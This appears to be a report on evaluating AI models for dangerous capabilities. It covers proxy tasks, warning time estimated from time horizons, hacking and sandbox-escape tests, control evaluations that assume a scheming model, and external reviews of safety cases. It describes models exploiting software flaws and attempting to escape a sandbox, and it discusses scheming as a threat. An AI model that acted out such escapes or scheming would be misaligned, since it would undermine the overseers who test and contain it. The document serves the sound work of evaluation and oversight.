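A proxy task only slightly easier than the threat gives a developer little warning, because the first model to pass it may be almost able to cause the harm. A much easier proxy gives earlier warning, and failing it is more convincing evidence of inability. But even harmless models soon pass it, and the developer then needs another argument that they lack the dangerous capability. Evaluators have to choose a difficulty before they know how fast models will improve.

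### The gap between warning and danger

A developer who plans to keep training stronger models has to know that it won't produce a dangerous one before the next round of tests. According to Barnett and Thiergart, watching for precursors works only if the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability is large enough, and the tests frequent enough, for evaluators to see the precursor in time.

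Barnett and Thiergart measure the gap between the precursor and the danger in units of computing power, and conclude that nobody can robustly justify assuming it is large enough. No method predicts the gap's size or shows that it exists. The precursor and the danger may both depend on the same underlying skill, and so appear together. For example, an agent that gets better at noticing its own mistakes might learn to move between machines and to finish the whole robbery at about the same time. A small increase in training could also take a model from having few of the precursors to having all of them.

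Models can improve a lot between releases. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person five hours. The estimate was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. A developer using a six-hour task as a proxy for a ten-hour threat could have seen the earlier model usually fail at both and the later one usually succeed at both. The jump may have been smaller or larger, since the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

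### Turning the gap into months

These figures are *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. If a proxy and a threat differ only in length, the time between a model managing the proxy and a model managing the threat is

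**warning time = doubling time × log₂(length of threat ÷ length of proxy)**

A proxy an eighth as long as the threat is three doublings below it, which gives 10.8 months. Suppose a specialist would need 40 hours to rob the company in the running example:

| Length of proxy | Doublings below the threat | Warning if horizons double every 3.6 months | Warning if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
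| 20 hours | 1 | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 5 hours | 3 | 11 months | 21 months |
| 75 minutes | 5 | 18 months | 35 months |

The last column uses the average rate from 2019 to 2025 reported in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). A developer who chose a five-hour proxy in early 2025 and assumed that rate would have expected almost two years' warning. At the newer rate, the warning is about half as long.

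How much warning a developer needs depends on how often it tests and how long it takes to respond. If new models arrive every two and a half months and a harder test takes six months to build, the developer needs eight and a half months of warning. That is about 2.4 doublings, so the proxy should be no more than a fifth as long as the threat.

The strongest models may no longer fail a proxy set well below the threat. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, so these models would probably pass every proxy in the table. A 30-hour proxy would be harder but would give only about a month and a half of warning. A developer arguing that such a model couldn't carry out a 40-hour attack needs a proxy that is hard for some reason other than length.

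### Where the estimate can go wrong

The formula compares the two tasks at the same success rate, but an attacker may accept a much lower rate. Evaluators who wait until a model passes the proxy half the time may therefore wait too long. Suppose, as a rough rule, that each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success. A model with even odds on the five-hour proxy would then have odds of 1 to 8 on the 40-hour robbery, so it would already succeed at the robbery about 11% of the time.

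If a 1% success rate at the robbery is enough to worry the evaluators, they get the full 11 months of warning only if they notice when the agent reaches 1% on the proxy. Ruling out a rate that high takes 459 runs without a success. The 90 runs they planned earlier rule out only rates of 5% or more, and under the same rule an agent that reaches 5% on the proxy is about two months from 1% on the robbery, even though the proxy is an eighth as long.

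Multiplying a task's length by the same factor also does not always raise its difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A three-minute proxy for a 24-minute threat would be an eighth as long but would give almost no warning.

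The task lengths are partly guesses. In January 2026, METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this kind of uncertainty through the analysis and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects the proxy and the threat equally cancels out in the formula, but if the evaluators have overestimated only the robbery's length by a factor of 2.3, they lose about four of their 11 months.

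Even when the lengths are right, a time horizon is an average over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed about a third. A model could therefore manage a particular attack long before its horizon reaches the attack's length.

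Task length also leaves out much of what makes an attack hard, such as people trying to stop it, irreversible mistakes, and laboratory work. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result rather than a program checking it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The 3.6-month figure is therefore more relevant to hacking than to planning a biological attack.

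The difference between tidy tests and real work can be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months. If the proxy is tidy and the threat is messy, the warning time could be longer than the formula suggests by roughly that much.

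A developer shouldn't count on the extra time. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, people made the main decisions and checked the model's results, so the model was left with the tidier parts of the work. Models are also getting better at judgement. METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on tasks such as designing new tests of AI systems, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. However, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design such tests, its staff considered none of the results useful.

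### Proxies that models have used up

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 35 of Cybench's hacking challenges, ten times each, and the model solved all of them every time. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about leading models.

It now relies more on tests with real software. On CyberGym, a model receives a general description of a known flaw and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the 1,507 tasks in one attempt each, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Another test uses flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla fixed in the next version. The model receives 50 kinds of crash and has to turn one into a working attack on part of the browser, with some of the browser's outer defences missing. Opus 4.6 managed this only twice in several hundred earlier attempts, while Mythos Preview did it very reliably.

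Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, so Anthropic removed them and ran the test again. Mythos Preview still did best, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than before. Anthropic read a few records, and its explanation is that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two flaws as promising but couldn't exploit them, and looked harder at the others once they were gone. The two flaws had made the task harder for Sonnet 4.6, just as hints lowered some agents' scores.

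The newer tests are better than contest puzzles at showing what a model can do, but we learn less when a model fails them. In outside tests, Mythos Preview failed to find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to contain a program. This is weak evidence of inability, because the model's performance on those tests was still rising when it reached the token limit.

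#### Tests of AI research

Anthropic also used a set of tests to rule out that a model could greatly speed up AI research, which might start a feedback loop of ever faster progress. The tasks measured skills that such research probably requires, such as making a calculation run faster on a chip. Anthropic expressed the pass marks in hours of human work. On the chip task, a 300-fold speed-up counted as 40 hours, and Mythos Preview reached 399-fold. The models just before it had also passed the marks for top human performance, so the tests can no longer rule out this capability.

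One replacement is to measure the pace of progress. Anthropic combines the results of hundreds of tests into one score for each model and plots the best scores over time. A steady trend would rule out the danger, because it would mean that AI can't be speeding up progress much. But the trend had steepened by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic divided the earlier period from the later one. The company then had to argue that something other than AI was the cause. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said they had received little help from the models of the time.

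Anthropic also asked its technical staff how much more productive the model made them. The average answer was about four times, but Anthropic estimated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, partly because experiments also need computing power. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic's main reason for its conclusion was that its staff used the model constantly and did not find it close to replacing them, especially its senior staff.

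These methods give much weaker early warning than the old tests did. The trend in scores reflects help from earlier models, as Anthropic acknowledges, so it can't show what the newest model will contribute. By November, the margin had become very small. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (1.3 to 3 times was plausible), and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. AI alone would then account for somewhat less than a doubling, and a doubling is Anthropic's own example of an acceleration that crosses its threshold.

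METR based that estimate on direct access to the company instead of a fixed set of tasks, so outsiders will find it hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers.

### When a model passes

A developer whose model passes a proxy can preserve the inability argument by building a harder proxy, but the cost rises quickly. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. If horizons go on doubling every 3.6 months, models would go from a 27-hour horizon to completing half of those tasks in about a month,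 so a developer could spend most of the tasks' useful life measuring how long they take people.

The developer can instead treat the capability as present without waiting for proof. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse and against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached the threshold that required these protections, but it could not rule this out, which it had done for earlier models. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google DeepMind took similar precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model reached the company's early-warning level for chemical and biological weapons.

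In each case the developer acted on a test that could not show the model was dangerous. Developers who do this will often take precautions against a harmless model. In the first version of the practice network, a pass raised the probability of danger only from 20% to 54%, so a developer who responded to every pass would do so unnecessarily almost half the time. This is a good policy when the burden of the precautions is small compared with the harm they are meant to prevent. Filters that block some legitimate biology questions easily meet that standard, but cancelling a model might not.

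Once a developer assumes that a model is capable, its case for safety depends on safeguards, which it must also test. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described this change in early 2025. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted then that inability arguments would fail within a year. His organisation was developing *control evaluations*, in which evaluators assume that the model is trying to cause harm. People invent strategies for the model, and evaluators check whether it could carry them out despite the developer's precautions. Lawrence Chan of METR said developers were "not at all" ready to rely on such tests.

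Safeguards take time to build and test, so developers should start on them and on the next proxy task while their models still fail the easy one.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Under its earlier rules, Anthropic had to decide for each danger whether a model had crossed the threshold that required the next level of protection, so its system cards emphasised which tests could rule a threshold in or out. In February 2026 it adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic still has to say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it now also publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models. It announced that its system cards would put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out.

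The new approach fits the evidence better, because several of the old tests could no longer rule anything out and no test that could prove danger had replaced them. If a model has crossed a threshold and the safeguards are already in place, Anthropic may now go into less detail about the threshold, since less depends on it. This is reasonable for known biological weapons, where Anthropic already applies the safeguards.

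The drawback of relying on overall judgement is that outsiders have less to hold the company to. If a developer announces a pass mark in advance, anyone can see when a model has exceeded it, whereas an overall judgement can be reconciled with almost any single result. Anthropic's decision not to make Mythos Preview generally available shows both the benefit and the drawback of judgement. Anthropic was cautious because of the model's hacking skills, but it notes that its policy didn't require the decision.

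### Whether to design the decisive test first

In 2024, Luca Righetti criticised the habit of moving to a harder test each time a model passes an easier one. He expected that models might match experts on every existing test by 2025 or 2026, and that many decision-makers would still find the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures such as pausing development. Because nobody had agreed what would prove danger, a developer could answer each pass by saying that the real task was harder.

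He proposed working backwards from a trial that would convince people. Researchers would give non-experts $50,000 each and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish in a basic laboratory. Half would have AI mentors and the rest would have only the internet. They would have to find the method, buy the equipment and get past suppliers' checks themselves, and anyone who succeeded would earn a large payment. Evaluators could then simplify this trial where it was too expensive or dangerous, knowing what each change left out.

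The Active Site trial came fairly close to this design, but AI gave no significant benefit on the core tasks, so the researchers never had to decide what success rate would be too high. Righetti wasn't sure whether 5% of participants succeeding would justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50%. The answer also depends on how many people succeed without AI. If half of them could make the virus too, the danger would be serious, but restricting AI models would do little to reduce it.

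There is a good case for continuing to use easier tests. When a model is far from dangerous, a full trial is expensive and gives a score near zero, which doesn't show whether one model is slightly better than another. A strictly easier test costs less, and a model will pass it before it can pass the full test. The developer only needs to have the full test ready by then, or be prepared to stop until it is. If the relationship between the two tests is uncertain, the developer can lower the pass mark on the easier one.

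That argument is right about easy tests, but developers have not met its condition. The Active Site trial took more than eight months from the first session to publication, not counting planning. A proxy that gives 11 months' warning leaves little time for such a trial, so researchers would have to start designing it before any model passed the proxy. Agreeing in advance on what result would justify stopping would cost far less than the trial. The precautionary decisions of 2025 show that developers will add filters without proof of danger, but they have not agreed on what evidence would make them accept anything more expensive.

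### The practice network, after a pass

The developer in the running example trains a new version of its agent, which reads the practice file in 120 of 180 runs. A specialist needs half an hour for the practice task and 40 hours for the robbery. Under the rule that each doubling in task length halves the odds of success, the agent would succeed at the robbery in about 2.4% of attempts. The rule is unreliable over such a large difference in length, but the evaluators can't dismiss the result.

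They turn to the simulated company with its AI defenders. This task takes a specialist ten hours, a quarter of the time needed for the robbery, so it can give at most two doublings of warning, or about seven months. Under the same rule, 117 failed runs would show with 99% confidence that the agent now succeeds at the real company less than 1% of the time, but would give no warning about the next version. Getting the full seven months of warning would take 459 failed runs. At $2,000 a run, twice the cost of a specialist's time, the 117 runs would cost $234,000 and the 459 runs would cost $918,000.

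The evaluators choose 117 runs, and the agent fails them all. Based on the task's length alone, it should have succeeded in about 9% of them, so the defenders probably stopped it. The result supports an inability argument for this version. The next version is due in three months, and the developer starts work on filters and monitoring for hacking without waiting for its results.

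## Judging someone else's argument from failure

Suppose the developer in the running example tells an outside reviewer only that the agent failed all 117 attempts to rob a simulated company, so it can't rob a well-defended real one. The reviewer didn't build the simulation and hasn't seen any of the runs. She has to work out whether the failures support that conclusion and, if not, what narrower conclusion they support.

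### What to ask, and in what order

| Question | Where the answer should be | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the developer claim, about which system, and until when? | The main claim, with a description of the system and its users | "The model is safe", with no version, tools or end date |
| Who might cause the harm, and how much harm counts? | The threat model | A single actor, whom the model happens to help least |
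| Does every plausible route need the tested skill? | The attack tree, and a note of who tried to add routes to it | "Experts agree that this skill matters" |
| Why could any model able to do the threat task also do the proxy? | A record of each change that turned the threat into the proxy | "The task is realistic" |
| What result would have counted as a pass? | A test plan dated before the first run | A mark chosen after the score, or one that no model could reach |
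| Did the model fail because it lacked the skill? | Records of the failed runs, and of a person doing the task with the same tools | A table of scores |
| How hard did the developer try to make the model succeed? | The training, tools and budgets, with scores at several budgets | "We used our standard prompts" |
| Has any model failed this task but passed a harder one? | Many models' results on both tasks | Results for one model |
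| What would change the developer's mind? | A list of the weakest premises, and of events that would end the case | "We will keep monitoring" |

The questions about the claim, the actors, the routes and the order of difficulty come first because a reviewer can check the answers without running a model. If the answers are bad, more failed runs won't fix the argument. Missing run records are less serious, since the developer can usually supply them.

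In the running example, the reviewer asks for the attack tree and finds a route in which the agent persuades an employee to email it the file. The simulation has no employees, so the 117 failures provide no evidence about that route. She also asks how the developer got from the simulation to the real company. With 99% confidence, 117 failures show only that the agent succeeds in the simulation less than about 3.9% of the time. The developer got its figure of 1% for the real company by relying on its rule about how difficulty rises with task length.

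She can therefore accept the narrower claim that this version of the agent, with the tools and budget tested, would probably fail at least 99% of the time if it tried to rob a well-defended company through its network. The claim doesn't cover the next version, which arrives in three months.

### The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

Six reviewers assessed Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. The argument relies on tests of two abilities that Google DeepMind considers prerequisites for covert harm.

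The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. It divides a case into claims, the evidence for them, and the arguments that connect the two. Reviewers then search for *defeaters*, reasons a step might not hold. A case is complete when no remaining credible doubt could change its conclusion, or when somebody has assessed the remaining risks and explained why they are acceptable.

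The search for defeaters went roughly as follows:

1. Each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody's opinion would steer the others.
2. The team tried to establish what decision the case supported, what system it covered and where people would use that system.
3. Two reviewers took one branch of the argument each, looked for defeaters at every step and then criticised each other's lists.
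4. The team looked for counterexamples to the main premises and checked whether the cited sources supported them.
5. The team wrote *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments that the case does not justify its conclusion.

The reviewers tried throughout to show that the system was not safe to deploy, in order to offset the tendency of a case's authors to look for confirmation.

#### A claim wider than its evidence

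Google DeepMind's main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the supporting argument covered only harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that the company had chosen the broader wording deliberately, because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm of any kind. They recommended narrowing the claim or adding arguments covering the other ways a model could cause harm.

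Other terms were too vague to check. The case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it, partly from New York's RAISE Act, as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The tests mainly examined the model by itself, although employees might use it with extra tools and a memory of earlier sessions. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the case had supported a decision to deploy the model or was research.

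The reviewers also disputed the premise that a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm. Under that premise, showing that the model lacks either one is enough. The reviewers argued that one ability might be sufficient for severe harm, so the developer should show that the model lacks both. Similarly, when no single step is on every route through an attack tree, an evaluator has to show that the model fails at enough steps to block every route.

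Google DeepMind supported the premise partly by claiming that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers offered two counterexamples, neither of which required anyone to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

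CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the claim as worded. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they are less informative about whether someone could deliberately cause such damage without concealment.

One counter-case was about the company rather than the model. Test results for one version of a model don't automatically apply to the next, so a developer also has to show that it controls changes, protects its testing software from interference and gives someone authority to stop a deployment. Google DeepMind's case covered none of this. The company said the case would hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie that limit to anything measurable.

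The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be harsh if it was only research. They describe the gaps as typical of the field, and could find them only because Google DeepMind published its reasoning in unusual detail.

Many of the doubts were apparent on first reading, but the reviewers had little contact with the company, so they spent time reconstructing what was missing. With closer contact, they say, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. Other reviewers should do that when they receive a case whose main claim is undefined.

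### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence was not enough to establish it.

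Anthropic had looked at only one field, AI research, which it called an "early proxy" for the others. A model's failure at AI research is reassuring about biology only if any model that could automate dangerous biological research could also automate AI research. METR thought the early-proxy claim was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it, for example one based on comparisons between models and human experts in several fields.

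METR also objected that AI could be dangerous without fully automating AI research. Progress could still speed up enormously if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. Full automation is therefore harder than what the threat requires.

The main evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 of its employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an estimate of 40% would have counted as evidence of safety. Five employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant, and one never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but pointed out that following up only the worrying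 answers could bias the result. It recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%.

METR agreed with the conclusion largely because of evidence from elsewhere. It had run its own tests of the model, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Without such evidence, METR says, it would probably have disagreed. A reviewer should therefore give separate verdicts on whether the conclusion is true and whether the developer's evidence supports it. Otherwise readers may assume that the survey was convincing, and the developer may rely on a similar one before releasing its next model, when there will be no evidence from public use.

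The review also took about two months, from 6 March to 8 May. METR published two versions, one of which allowed for corrections that it expected Anthropic to make (METR, 2026). By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review did not cover.

#### Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, outside reviewers examined the public evidence in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. They agreed that the model probably did not cross CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. But they thought the decision depended too much on the opinions of a few people. The exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three commented on chemical weapons.

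They were most concerned about the lack of outside checks. Anthropic had given third parties a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, such as the model acting on its own. It had not disclosed any independent assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, even though its own judgement of that risk relied heavily on opinion and it had become less confident in that judgement.

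The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had given the model too few resources for the RNA design task. People were told to spend no more than two to three hours, while the model got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens. The reviewers estimated that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They valued the tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. Those figures would put the ratio at 6 to 15, not counting the processor.

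The exact spending ratio doesn't matter much. An attacker has no reason to limit spending on a model to what a specialist earns in an afternoon, so equal spending would not make the test adequate either. The reviewers' request that Anthropic show how the score changes as the budget grows is more useful. The complaint about spending also affects only part of Anthropic's case, which relied mainly on the model's poor judgement and lack of original ideas.

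### Making developers state their assumptions

Reviewers often have to reconstruct a developer's assumptions before they can criticise them. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulation require developers to publish and justify each assumption behind their evaluations, and that independent experts review the justifications.

Their list has three assumptions for an existing model: the evaluators have considered every relevant way to cause harm, a model that fails the proxies can't do the dangerous tasks, and the evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities. Forecasts about future models need seven more. For example, the developer has to track everything that could make the next model more capable, including computing power, better data and new training methods. It also has to show that its forecasts are accurate, which is difficult because developers have no track record of such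 forecasts and may train only a few more generations of models before one is dangerous.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators halt development, and some deployments, if the developer doesn't list its assumptions or if experts find its justifications for them inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. The developer would therefore bear the burden of proof, and an unexamined assumption would count against the model.

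Barnett and Thiergart believe that nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions for AI systems acting on their own, so regulators who applied the rule as written might have to stop work on any advanced model whose safety depended on evaluations. Barnett and Thiergart accept that consequence. A government that doesn't could still adopt the duty to publish and justify the list, which is a small burden and would have exposed the gap in Anthropic's "early proxy" claim before METR had to look for it.

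Existing law requires less. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) quotes Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act gives little guidance on what these evaluations should contain. A developer could follow a standard protocol exactly without explaining why a model's failure on the test shows that it is safe. The EU's Code of Practice adds some detail for developers who sign it, including a rule that testing effort should match the abilities of likely misusers.

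The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law when the paper appeared in February 2026. It relied mainly on standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, in which testing and evaluation are a core activity throughout a system's life. Anthropic has since proposed legal obligations for developers that would prioritise biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Its own *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on how it selects outside reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews should contain.

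*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* attributes the EU's restraint to how quickly evaluation changes, which would soon make detailed rules obsolete. This is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but a much weaker objection to requiring developers to justify their assumptions, because they would have to explain why their proxy is easier than the threat whatever test they used.

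### Tasks that outsiders cannot see

Developers can't publish everything a reviewer needs. A full description of a realistic biological task might help someone make a weapon, and a published hacking task may end up in the next model's training data. Yet a reviewer who can't see a task will find it hard to judge whether it is easier than carrying out the threat.

Ho and Berg found in 2025 that automatically graded question sets were the only biological tests whose results outsiders could clearly interpret, because the makers usually publish example questions. Developers disclosed too little about other tests for outsiders to tell what a given performance meant. Models have since done so well on the common question sets that the results outsiders understand best now provide little evidence that a current model lacks a dangerous capability.

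Developers may withhold details for commercial reasons as well as for safety. In a risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic explains that it removed some text because publishing it would increase the risk of misuse, and other text because it was commercially sensitive and the public benefit did not justify revealing it. Anthropic gave the removed text to an internal team that challenges its conclusions, and planned to share it with some outside reviewers. Developers should give the reason for each removal, since a reader may accept the safety reason but not the commercial one.

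#### What could replace publication

A developer can usually publish the structure of its argument without the dangerous content. It can say that the proxy omits a stage of the work, supplies certain information or allows more time than an attacker would have, and explain why each change should help the model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers who withhold evidence say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

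Even without secret material, outsiders can check whether a developer has answered the basic questions. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the cards were, without testing any models.

An independent laboratory could check the order of difficulty by running many models on both the secret proxy and a harder task. It would need to publish only how many models passed the harder task and how many of those failed the proxy. In the earlier example those numbers were 12 and 0, from which readers can calculate that up to 22% of capable models might fail the proxy.

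The developer could also use the same steps to build a harmless version of the task and publish that in full. Outsiders could look for faulty grading, missing tools and models that fail it for reasons other than lacking the capability. They couldn't find a fault that exists only in the secret version, so a trusted reviewer would still have to compare the two.

A developer can use a digital fingerprint to show that it didn't change its tasks after seeing the results. Before testing, it runs the task files and the test plan through a standard program that produces a short code, and publishes the code. The code doesn't reveal what the files contain, but changing even one character in them would produce a different code. A reviewer who later sees the files can confirm that they are the originals.

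#### Who gets to look

All of these methods except the structural summary require someone trustworthy to see the secret material. The Mythos 5.1 reviewers suggest that an outside assessor should see all the non-public data behind a decision, get answers to follow-up questions and publish its conclusions. They cite SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report as an example.

Few organisations know enough biology to judge these arguments, and some of them already work on the tests. SecureBio, for example, designed the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic uses in *Strategic warning for AI risk* to track its models' progress. That work makes SecureBio well qualified to review most of a biological safety case, but someone else should judge whether its test is easier than carrying out the threat.

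A reviewer also needs to be free to publish an unwelcome verdict. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's entire review, although it removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to let the developer remove only sensitive passages and to let METR disclose any removals. These terms seem the minimum for a credible review, because readers who see only approved reviews can't tell how many the developer blocked.

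Developers might not ask for an outside review at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one of the company's August 2026 report but did not. He would want the Trust to request one for the next report at the latest.

Wider access also increases the risk of misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's admission that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations its staff checked. But the case shows why developers should vet reviewers who receive hazardous tasks or unrestricted models, and why a few well-chosen reviewers may be safer than many.

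A reviewer who has seen secret material should tell readers which of her answers depend on it. In the running example, she publishes the narrower claim about robbing a company through its network. She adds that she read the run records herself, relied on the developer for other models' results, and saw no evidence about deceiving employees.
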